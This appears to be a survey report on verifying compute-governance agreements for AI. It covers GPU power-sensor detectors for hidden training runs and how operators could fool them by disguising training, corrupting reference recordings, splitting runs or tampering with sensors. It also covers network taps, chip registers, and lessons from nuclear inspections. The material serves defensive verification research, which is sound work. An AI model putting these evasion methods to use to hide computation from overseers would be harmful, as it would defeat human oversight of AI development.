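An alarm from this system shows that the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. When the chip ran ordinary work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is correct if the operator must declare everything, but it makes each alarm less informative. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions and perhaps an inspection but does not establish a breach.

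For comparison, Kimpson fitted a conventional detector to labelled examples of training from the same chip. It also caught all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of permitted inference. Detectors fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did worse on Kimpson's. One fitted to their disguised training wrongly labelled all the prompt reading as training. Another, fitted only to their ordinary recordings, wrongly flagged just 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one of the hidden runs completely. The two sets of recordings came from different equipment, and Kimpson's copy of the detector was also somewhat less accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data than they had reported. Still, the results give verifiers reason to be cautious about using a ready-made detector at a new site.

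A model fitted to only one kind of work could also help a verifier confirm that a declared training run is what the operator says it is. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports on a model fitted only to power readings from the training of Llama language models. The model rated the training of another family, Qwen, as similar, and rated inference and the training of an image-recognition network as less similar. BERT, an older type of language model, was close to the boundary.

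### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's system depends on a good reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. The recording can be incomplete even if nobody is cheating. For example, the operator might declare three kinds of work while the verifier records only one.

In the simplest case, some work is missing from both parts of the reference: the recordings from which the system learns what is normal, and those that set the threshold. The system then treats that work as suspicious. When Kimpson built a reference from answer generation alone, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier will notice at once and can record the missing work.

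The failure is harder to notice if the work is missing from the first part but present in the second. The system has not learned that the work is normal, so it gives the work a high score. Because most of the second part must score below the threshold, these high scores raise the threshold enough that training falls below it too. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first part but kept it in the second, the threshold rose to 0.786. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so it looked better than the working version if judged only by its alarms.

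An operator who corrupts the reference on purpose can also blind the monitor without causing any alarms on permitted work.

Kimpson concludes that inspectors should supervise the recording closely enough to be sure that the operator is not training at the time. They should test the finished monitor on fresh recordings of each permitted kind of work, and run some known training to check that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of such training, and the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes this check may still miss disguised training, which is harder to recognise than ordinary training, so some of the test runs should closely resemble permitted work.

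The reference should also cover several days. A short reference from a single session flagged 11% of the rest of that session and 29% of answer generation on other days. The full reference, which includes recordings from different days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows across five recordings of answer generation, and each was the first window in its recording.

Even with a complete reference, the margin between the threshold and the lowest scores from hidden runs was small. Kimpson estimated that slightly different recordings could have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641, and the hidden run that most resembled permitted work had windows scoring as low as 0.658. The probe's recorder also lacked a filter against very fast fluctuations, which may have distorted the idle recordings that helped set the threshold.

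The permitted work all came from one small model with 168 million parameters. A company that serves many models to millions of users would have to declare and record far more work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method performs as the list grows. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and they did not include the kind that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. These limits matter more than the near-perfect detection rate, which mainly shows that the method can succeed when the permitted work is simple and the verifier has recorded all of it.

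Nobody has yet published a comparable test on a working data centre. The closest work, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), is a simulation that tracks the rhythm of training steps in the power supply of a whole site. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took at least two readings a second. A single meter would be far easier to install than a probe on every chip. But the method detects any load with a similar rhythm, and the researchers based the simulated inference partly on a guess about how a busy data centre behaves.

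## Whether a developer could still hide a training run

Most of the 2026 experiments tested whether a verifier could recognise disguised training on chips it was already monitoring. A developer could also try to hide the chips from the verifier, divide the work or interfere with the sensors. Each approach leaves different evidence, so a sensor that works against one may be useless against another.

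### Four kinds of concealment

A developer could train on chips or at a site that it never declared, where the verifier would have no meters to record the run. But the developer would still have to buy the chips, power and cool them, and employ people to run them, all of which leaves records and witnesses. It would also have to pay for a separate site and keep it secret throughout the run. Four of the methods that Baker and colleagues proposed could reveal such a site: chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

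A developer could split a run among several cloud companies or locations, so that no single part is large enough to attract attention. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to "structuring" in finance, where a money launderer breaks a large sum into smaller transactions. A cloud company can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, because it has the records for all of them, but it sees only its own part of a run spread over several companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) therefore suggests that cloud companies share information about customers who buy from several of them, and that each company check whether seemingly separate customers are really the same one.

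Splitting a training run across sites has become easier as researchers have developed methods that exchange data less often. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), traffic between the sites might still reveal a split run, but it would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman estimates that dispersed training would cost about three times as much as training at a single site, and recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes and inspections as countermeasures.

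A developer at a monitored site could alter training so that its signature resembles permitted work. The altered run would still leave traces in the chips' power use and in the data they exchange. Such changes also cut training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The earlier example's 10^26 FLOP run took about 32,000 H100s 90 days. If the same slowdown applied at that scale, finishing in 90 days would take roughly 44,000 to 103,000 chips, which would give the verifier more chips on which to find evidence of training. The proposed countermeasures are to train detectors on known disguises, compare the work with recordings of permitted work, and monitor for longer.

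A developer could also tamper with the sensors or their records. This might leave a broken seal, a gap in the data or conflicting readings from two instruments. Tampering is easy if the readings pass through software the developer controls, and much harder if the verifier owns the sensor and has sealed it in an enclosure. Proposed remedies include chips that sign their readings, and inspectors who supervise the recording of permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves visible signs, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply. A treaty could also make interference itself a breach, as the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment did, so that the verifier would not have to prove what the developer was hiding.

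### Who has the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". They argue that training requires extra computation that no software change can remove, and that a large run needs many chips, which have to exchange data. If the verifier can trust the chips' readings, the developer can only make training harder to recognise by making it slower or more expensive, which Rahman and Tajdari consider uneconomic for the largest models. Their experiments partly support this view, since their detector caught nearly all disguised training on machines with two or more chips. On single chips it missed an average of 6.2%, excluding disguises designed with inside knowledge of the detector.

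The economic part of the argument is the weakest because it depends on who is paying. If concealment doubled the cost, a company competing for customers might well give up, but a government that believed the model would give it a military advantage might not. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a government might accept a doubling. Rahman and Tajdari do not estimate what a state would be willing to spend.

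Their conclusion also depends on chips being protected against false readings, and Kimpson and colleagues point out in their study of energy use that these protections do not yet exist. An external meter avoids the problem, but they found that total energy use sets only a loose limit on hidden computation. That result is for a single chip. In a data centre, the operator also decides how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out how much this would loosen the limit.

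The detection experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari were also narrow, covering at most eight chips at once. Gargiulo and Kulp describe their disguises as a first look, not a comprehensive test. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's lowest detection rates came from tests in which the simulated evader was allowed to study the detector. In all three studies, the people who built the detector also designed the disguises. An independent team with a large budget and months to prepare might design better ones.

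The only test at the scale of a data centre is a simulation, in which Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise against a single power meter for the whole site. One disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. When the verifier combined a full day of recordings, it caught 87% of the 200 simulated runs that used this disguise. For 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the evidence was not building up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

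Much of the disagreement is about whether the developer or the verifier can adapt last. Rahman and Tajdari's detector did best against disguises it had been trained on, but a state hiding one important run could study the published detectors, prepare a disguise in private and use it only once. The verifier could respond by keeping some of its methods secret, as Shavit suggested, or by storing its recordings and analysing them again with better detectors, though the later analysis might reveal a violation only after the developer had finished the model.

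### False alarms across a data centre

Even a good detector may raise more alarms than inspectors can investigate. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. If 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, there would be about 11,000 an hour. If each took an inspector ten minutes to check, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. This assumes that the verifier watches every chip. If the alarms were not independent, the average would be the same but they would come in bursts.

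One alarm is also very little evidence about the true rate. If alarms occur at random, seeing exactly one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 in the same period. Dividing by 8.8 hours gives between 0.003 and 0.6 an hour for each chip:

| False alarms per chip per hour | Per hour from 100,000 chips | Per hour from a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
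| 0.003 (lower limit) | 300 | 1 |
| 0.11 (as measured) | 11,000 | 34 |
| 0.6 (upper limit) | 60,000 | 180 |

Even the upper limit may be too low for a working data centre, because Kimpson's chip was idle for most of the test.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the verifier watches only a random sample of chips. By the formula Shavit used for inspections, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip from a hidden run that occupies 1% of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, such a run would use 1,000, which could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at the speed assumed earlier. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold, so a small sample can catch runs well below the legal limits. But even 34 alarms an hour is a lot for inspectors to handle, and if the sample includes only one or two chips from the hidden run, catching it depends heavily on the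 detector working on those chips.

A verifier can reduce the number further by waiting for evidence to accumulate. Kimpson and colleagues did this in their data-centre simulation. They scored each five-minute recording by how strongly it suggested training and compared the score with those of 5,000 recordings of permitted work:

p = (1 + number of permitted recordings that scored at least as high) / 5,001

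evidence factor = 1 / (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies the factors as the recordings come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary recording, with a p of 0.5, has a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. A suspicious one, with a p of 0.01, has a factor of 5. Five suspicious recordings in a row give 3,125, enough for an alarm after 25 minutes.

If the errors in different recordings are independent, a site that does only permitted work has less than a one in 1,000 chance of setting off this alarm, however long the verifier watches. Simulating 2,000 days of permitted work produced three false alarms. If the verifier instead acted on every recording that passed a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would get about three false alarms a day at each site, since a day contains 288 recordings. The same approach could combine evidence from many chips, because a large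 run would affect many of them for weeks.

Combining evidence works much less well when errors share a cause. If a company updates its software, thousands of chips may start doing lawful work that the verifier has never recorded, and they may all keep triggering alarms. Together, those alarms would look like overwhelming evidence of training when there was none. Kimpson and colleagues name several other lawful sources of a training-like rhythm, including large batches of inference and a GPU's power-management system. They suggest that verifiers keep a list of known rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their instruments.

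A data centre may install batteries to smooth its power draw and protect the grid, and these can hide the rhythm of a training run's power use from a meter at the site's entrance. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries.

### Reinforcement learning

The detectors and many of the proposed rules treat training and inference as separate activities, but a single reinforcement learning run contains both. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve models' reasoning and their ability to carry out tasks. In each cycle of a run, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

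Generating the answers is inference, because the model's parameters stay fixed during generation. Suppose a developer trains once on every token the model generates. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the computation. If the developer discards three of every four answers before training, generation's share rises to 57%.

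Generation can take an even larger share of the chips' time, because a chip generating one token at a time is often waiting for data from memory. If the chip computes at a sixth of its training speed, generation takes two thirds of the chip-hours, even when the developer uses every answer.

During training, developers often use some chips to write answers and others to update the model. A perfect detector on a chip that only writes answers would correctly report inference, even though the chip was part of a training run. Conversely, Kimpson's monitor raised alarms over a test program that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. In both cases the sensor detects the type of arithmetic, which is not enough to establish whether someone is improving a model.

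This is a problem for a treaty that limits training but not inference. If the limit covers only the updates, a developer could do more than half of a run's computation without it counting toward the limit. If the limit also covers the generated answers, the verifier has to know what each answer was for. A chip could write the same text for a customer or for a training run, and its power use would look the same. A company might also save customer conversations and decide months later to train on them.

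Existing laws tend to count all the computation that goes into a model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's training computation, and California's law expressly includes reinforcement learning. These rules can work because companies calculate their own totals and know what they used the generated text for, but an outside verifier with only a power meter doesn't know how the text was used.

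The 2026 experiments help little with this problem. The data-centre simulation covered runs in which the chips work in step, and did not include reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues also note that a site may have permission for some training, such as small fine-tuning jobs, and that their method would detect the rhythm of those jobs too. A treaty could avoid part of the difficulty by requiring operators to declare all large computing jobs, whether training or inference. The verifier would then need other evidence to check what each job produced and where the results went.

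### Network taps

Data leaves a computing site mainly through its network cables, so a verifier could monitor those. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre's chips and the outside world. It would calculate hashes, or digital fingerprints, of all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the data.

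The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust. The facility would repeat the declared work and check whether it produced the same output. If a site declared one model but secretly used another to answer customers, the facility's answers should differ from the site's.

The design also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in details that a hash would not reveal, such as the exact timing of the data. The device would even out the timing and overwrite parts of the data's addressing information with random numbers. Both sides would contribute to these numbers, each committing to its part before seeing the other's. The operator would need to be sure that the device was not leaking trade secrets, so an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, would give the operator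 a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

A tap of this kind would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not prevent the training itself. Someone could still carry the model out on a disk, so the site would also need physical security. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared sites from their study. They also leave open how to repeat AI work exactly, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. They have not built the device, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They are also studying taps on the connections between chips, which could record the data exchanged during training.

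### Chip registers and location checks

Sensors and taps help only at sites that the verifier knows about. To find AI chips elsewhere, governments could keep a register of who owns each chip and update it whenever one is sold or destroyed. Entries could be wrong, so inspectors would have to check from time to time that the chips were where their owners said.

A chip can help with this by answering messages from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be:

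greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is no more than 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method can only narrow its location to an area.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to stop smuggling, and the tool lets US export officials audit where chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia had not given a start date for the requirement. For comparison, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips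 worldwide.

Location checks of this type are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate cited by Voltgrid News. They can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres or show who is renting a chip. Nvidia's tool relies on signed reports that are available only on the company's newer chips, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a chip's location.

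Someone with physical access to a chip might extract the stored secret key that these checks use to identify it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Ansari assessed 20 ways of using hardware to enforce AI rules and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips to count their operations, were among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

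## What the sensors would reveal, and whether governments would accept them

A sensor good enough to catch a hidden training run would also collect information that an honest operator has reason to protect. A state might therefore refuse monitoring even if it had no plan to cheat. Such refusals have stopped arms control agreements before.

### Why arms control is rare

Rival states could often save money by agreeing to limit their arms, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned.

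Coe and Vaynman express this in a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm. If there are no inspections, and leaving out a discount for future gains, the agreement can hold only if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the other side's spies and satellites detect it, S the total value that the agreement saves, G how much better off a successful cheater is than one that is caught, and k the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

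Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and the agreement saves 20. If the gain from success, G, is 50, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If G is 100, the chance must be 39%. If G is 250, even certain detection is not enough, because a 10% chance of such a large gain is worth more than the whole agreement.

Inspections raise the chance of detecting a violation, but they also give the inspecting state an advantage over the inspected one in a war or an arms race. If that advantage is large, no amount of access makes an agreement possible. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. AI sensors would raise some, which would make an agreement less attractive to an honest state, because it could be punished despite complying.

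The historical cases fit the argument well. Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

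Large data centres are a little like those warships, since satellites can find them and estimate their power. Without the operator's cooperation, it is much harder to learn what the chips are doing.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

In an August 2026 article, Daley applied this work to AI by imagining a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and larger runs would be forbidden unless declared and monitored. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, which a jointly run secretariat would compare with lists of chips. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, the limited kind of inspection used at chemical plants.

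The agreement would alert each government to the other's progress without limiting that progress. But Daley warns of three difficulties that make one another worse.

Data that show a state is complying would also reveal some of its secrets. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, while the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI chips fall between the two. A large cluster is easy to recognise as an industrial site, but it may do commercial, scientific and military work in the same week. A monitor checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a state can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

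Better analysis can also extract intelligence from records that look harmless. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Those reports, combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers, might reveal when the laboratory expects to finish a model. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI could help a rival learn from stored data.

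Measurements can show how small a training run the system would detect and how often it would raise false alarms, but politicians decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. Opponents of an agreement can cite any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents at home then demand stronger monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Whether this is possible against a hostile government remains, in Daley's word, "conjecture".

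Daley assumes that both governments want warning, and acknowledges that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, this is the case where the prize is so large that even certain detection does not deter. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, is more sceptical, arguing that agreements that count and cap weapons do not suit AI because it is a general-purpose capability, and that China would gain from slowing its rivals while it catches up.

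Researchers also disagree about whether secrecy or politics is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition is so troublesome mainly because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon conclude from nuclear history that the primary obstacles have been political. A sensor that protected secrets better could make an agreement possible if Coe and Vaynman are right, but it would help much less if Panda and McKeon are.

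### What a power reading could expose

Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of many neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp's training detector measures the current in the same kind of cable, and was nearly as accurate with 38,000 readings a second as with ten million. If one layer of a model takes a millisecond to run, the slower rate gives 38 readings per layer. Such a probe could therefore collect enough detail to show individual layers, even if nobody intended it to.

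This does not prove that a rival could copy a leading model's design, because each network in Maia and colleagues' tests ran on a single GPU, and a model spread over hundreds of busy accelerators would be harder to read. But a company whose design is worth billions of dollars would want evidence that it was safe from copying, and the published experiments tested only whether the probe could detect training.

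The risk to users' text is less certain. Horvath and colleagues could count how many tokens a model generated, which reveals the length of an answer but not its words. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an operation uses depends partly on the values of the numbers, so the current carries some trace of the data. Nobody appears to have recovered a user's text from it. But Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted network packets could reveal the topic of a chatbot conversation, so timing may not be harmless.

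One way to protect these secrets is to measure less. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes sensor readings as noisy and coarse, and says this can be an advantage when leaks are the parties' main worry. Rahman and Tajdari's results support this idea, because their detector recognised training from one set of readings a second, too few to show the steps inside a model.

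Slower readings, however, would miss the brief dip that exposed Gargiulo and Kulp's most difficult disguise, so a verifier who accepts them to protect the operator's design also loses some protection against cheating.

Slow readings are much better at hiding how a model works than at hiding a laboratory's schedule. A year of hourly power readings would show when the laboratory's largest run began, how long it lasted and how often it stopped. Combined with a reasonable estimate of the chips' efficiency, the readings would also show roughly how much computation the run used. Daley expects a rival government to want these kinds of facts.

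Rules about a model's training data or abilities would raise greater privacy problems. Power readings cannot show whether a developer has followed such rules, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that verifying them may require access to the data and code themselves.

### How nuclear inspectors measured secret objects

The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by counting the neutrons that came through the closed missile canister. The count revealed little about how the warheads worked.

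Other measurements had to be filtered to protect secrets. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The American method was to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed how powerful the explosion was. The cable could also have picked up electrical signals that revealed the bomb's design, so the rules that the two governments agreed on in 1990 let the host fit devices that blocked those signals.

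An inspector needs much more sensitive data to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. The gamma rays from plutonium reveal its exact mixture of isotopes, which governments keep secret. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the radiation and show the inspector only a green or red light. The part between the detector and the inspector is called an information barrier.

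Physicists have proposed two kinds of test to put behind the barrier. An attribute test checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template test compares the object with recorded measurements of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The template test is harder to fool with a lump of plutonium, but the inspector first has to be sure the reference warhead was real.

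Both sides also have to trust the box. The host fears that it hides a transmitter, and the inspector fears that it hides a switch that turns the light green. One remedy is to build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the others away to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one copy out of ten, there is a 90% chance that the inspector will dismantle that copy and find the tampering, provided that it is visible.

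The processor is especially hard to check because a modern chip has billions of transistors. Physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a radiation detector around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered early Apple computers. The 6502 is simple enough for specialists to examine under a microscope, and its designers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Governments have tested information barriers in exercises but have never used them to verify that warheads were dismantled under a treaty.

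### A yes-or-no sensor for AI chips

The 2026 detectors correspond quite closely to the two nuclear tests. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector looks for an attribute, the signature of training. Kimpson's is a template test, which compares new readings with a reference recording of permitted work. It has the same weakness as the nuclear template test, because if the reference is wrong, the monitor can classify training as permitted work.

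An information barrier for a current probe would have to keep the detailed readings inside a sealed box and release only the result. The two governments would need to examine and agree on its program, and the verifier would need to know that the probe was still on the right cable. The governments would also need a procedure for updates, because a data centre's software may change every week, while a warhead's plutonium changes very little from year to year. Each new reference recording could require another round of checks.

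A very simple processor might be too slow to process the readings. The 6502 in those Apple computers ran at about a million cycles a second. At 38,000 readings a second, it would have only 26 cycles for each, enough for about ten simple instructions and probably too few to compute Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 features. At two readings a second, the rate Kimpson and colleagues used in their simulation of a site's power meter, it would have half a million cycles for each. Slow sensors would therefore be easier to trust as well as more private.

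Even a yes-or-no answer can leak secrets if the sensor gives it often enough. Power readings from smart cards have exposed encryption keys, so an operator would worry that a compromised sensor could find a key and encode it in its answers. Sending a 256-bit key this way would take less than five minutes at one answer a second, but more than eight months at one a day. Copying a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250,000 years even at one answer a second, so the main danger is that short secrets would leak. Daily answers would also suit the method of combining evidence over many recordings, but the verifier would learn of a violation later.

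The two sides would still have to work out what caused a red light. A nuclear inspector can ask to measure the same warhead again, but a computing job may have finished before anyone asks about it. The operator could store the detailed readings and give the verifier only their hash, so that the two sides could examine the original data together after an alarm. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a similar division for network data, in which small, simple devices would record the evidence and an isolated facility would examine random samples of it. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The design relies mainly on network taps, and no comparable design for power sensors appears to exist.

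### Ordinary security against emissions

Data centres have ordinary reasons to install shielding and batteries, both of which make monitoring from outside harder. As AI models become more valuable, governments may require more shielding to protect the models from theft.

An agreement could avoid disputes over the purpose of shielding by placing the verifier's sensors inside it, close to the chips. Operators could then protect the building as they liked, as long as the sensors kept working. START settled a similar argument over missile telemetry by requiring each side to hand it over. Operators would still have to accept a foreign device close to their most valuable chips.

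### Who is building the equipment

In the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes the field's members as "a small group of engineers".

One of the companies is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with repeated calculations to check declared work. Amodo has separate projects on power analysis, network-tap design and wiping a chip's memory. It notes that leaders from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development. Its account does not name the company's funders.

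Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with sensors and other instruments on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes the results, including failures. The 2026 detection studies had no such independent opponent. The same approach might help with Daley's concern that each side will exaggerate or dismiss possible ways to cheat. Daley wants independent teams to test systems and release their conclusions and margins of error, but not an evasion manual.

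Other groups are working on parts of the problem. RAND is hiring engineers to build prototypes, and TamperSec, a hardware security company, joined a planning workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated, according to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Much of the known funding comes from charities and research organisations. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists an incubator run by the funder Coefficient Giving, small research grants from the workshop's organisers, and a $10,000 honorarium from the Institute for Progress for winning proposals. It also suggests publishing sensor designs so that anyone can check that the sensors do not send out more than they should.

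These groups do not claim that the technology is ready. FAR.AI's report describes many of the approaches as "not yet ready to deploy at scale". David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

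An agreement might permit only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in verifying that chips run only approved models, because limits on training are harder to check. Power sensors are also better suited to enforcing an inference-only rule than a limit on training. Lui supports work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it entirely, since verified training would allow some AI development to continue.

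### Diplomacy and bills in 2026

When President Trump hosted President Xi in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also affirmed that humans must keep control of AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to prevent misunderstandings.

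On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without a limit on training, inspectors would have no rule to check power readings against.

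UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That oversight could mean anything from reading companies' reports to measuring their chips, and governments would have to negotiate what it includes.

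In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators with legal access to a company could ask for its records and question its staff, so they would need sensors much less than a foreign verifier would. But China would have no reason to trust American evaluators' findings.

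An AI agreement without any verification would not be unusual. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. If an agreement did include sensors, testing them would need to start well before the negotiations finished. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks that is too long for AI, and proposes short rounds of parallel national or unofficial tests that measure what each device detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.
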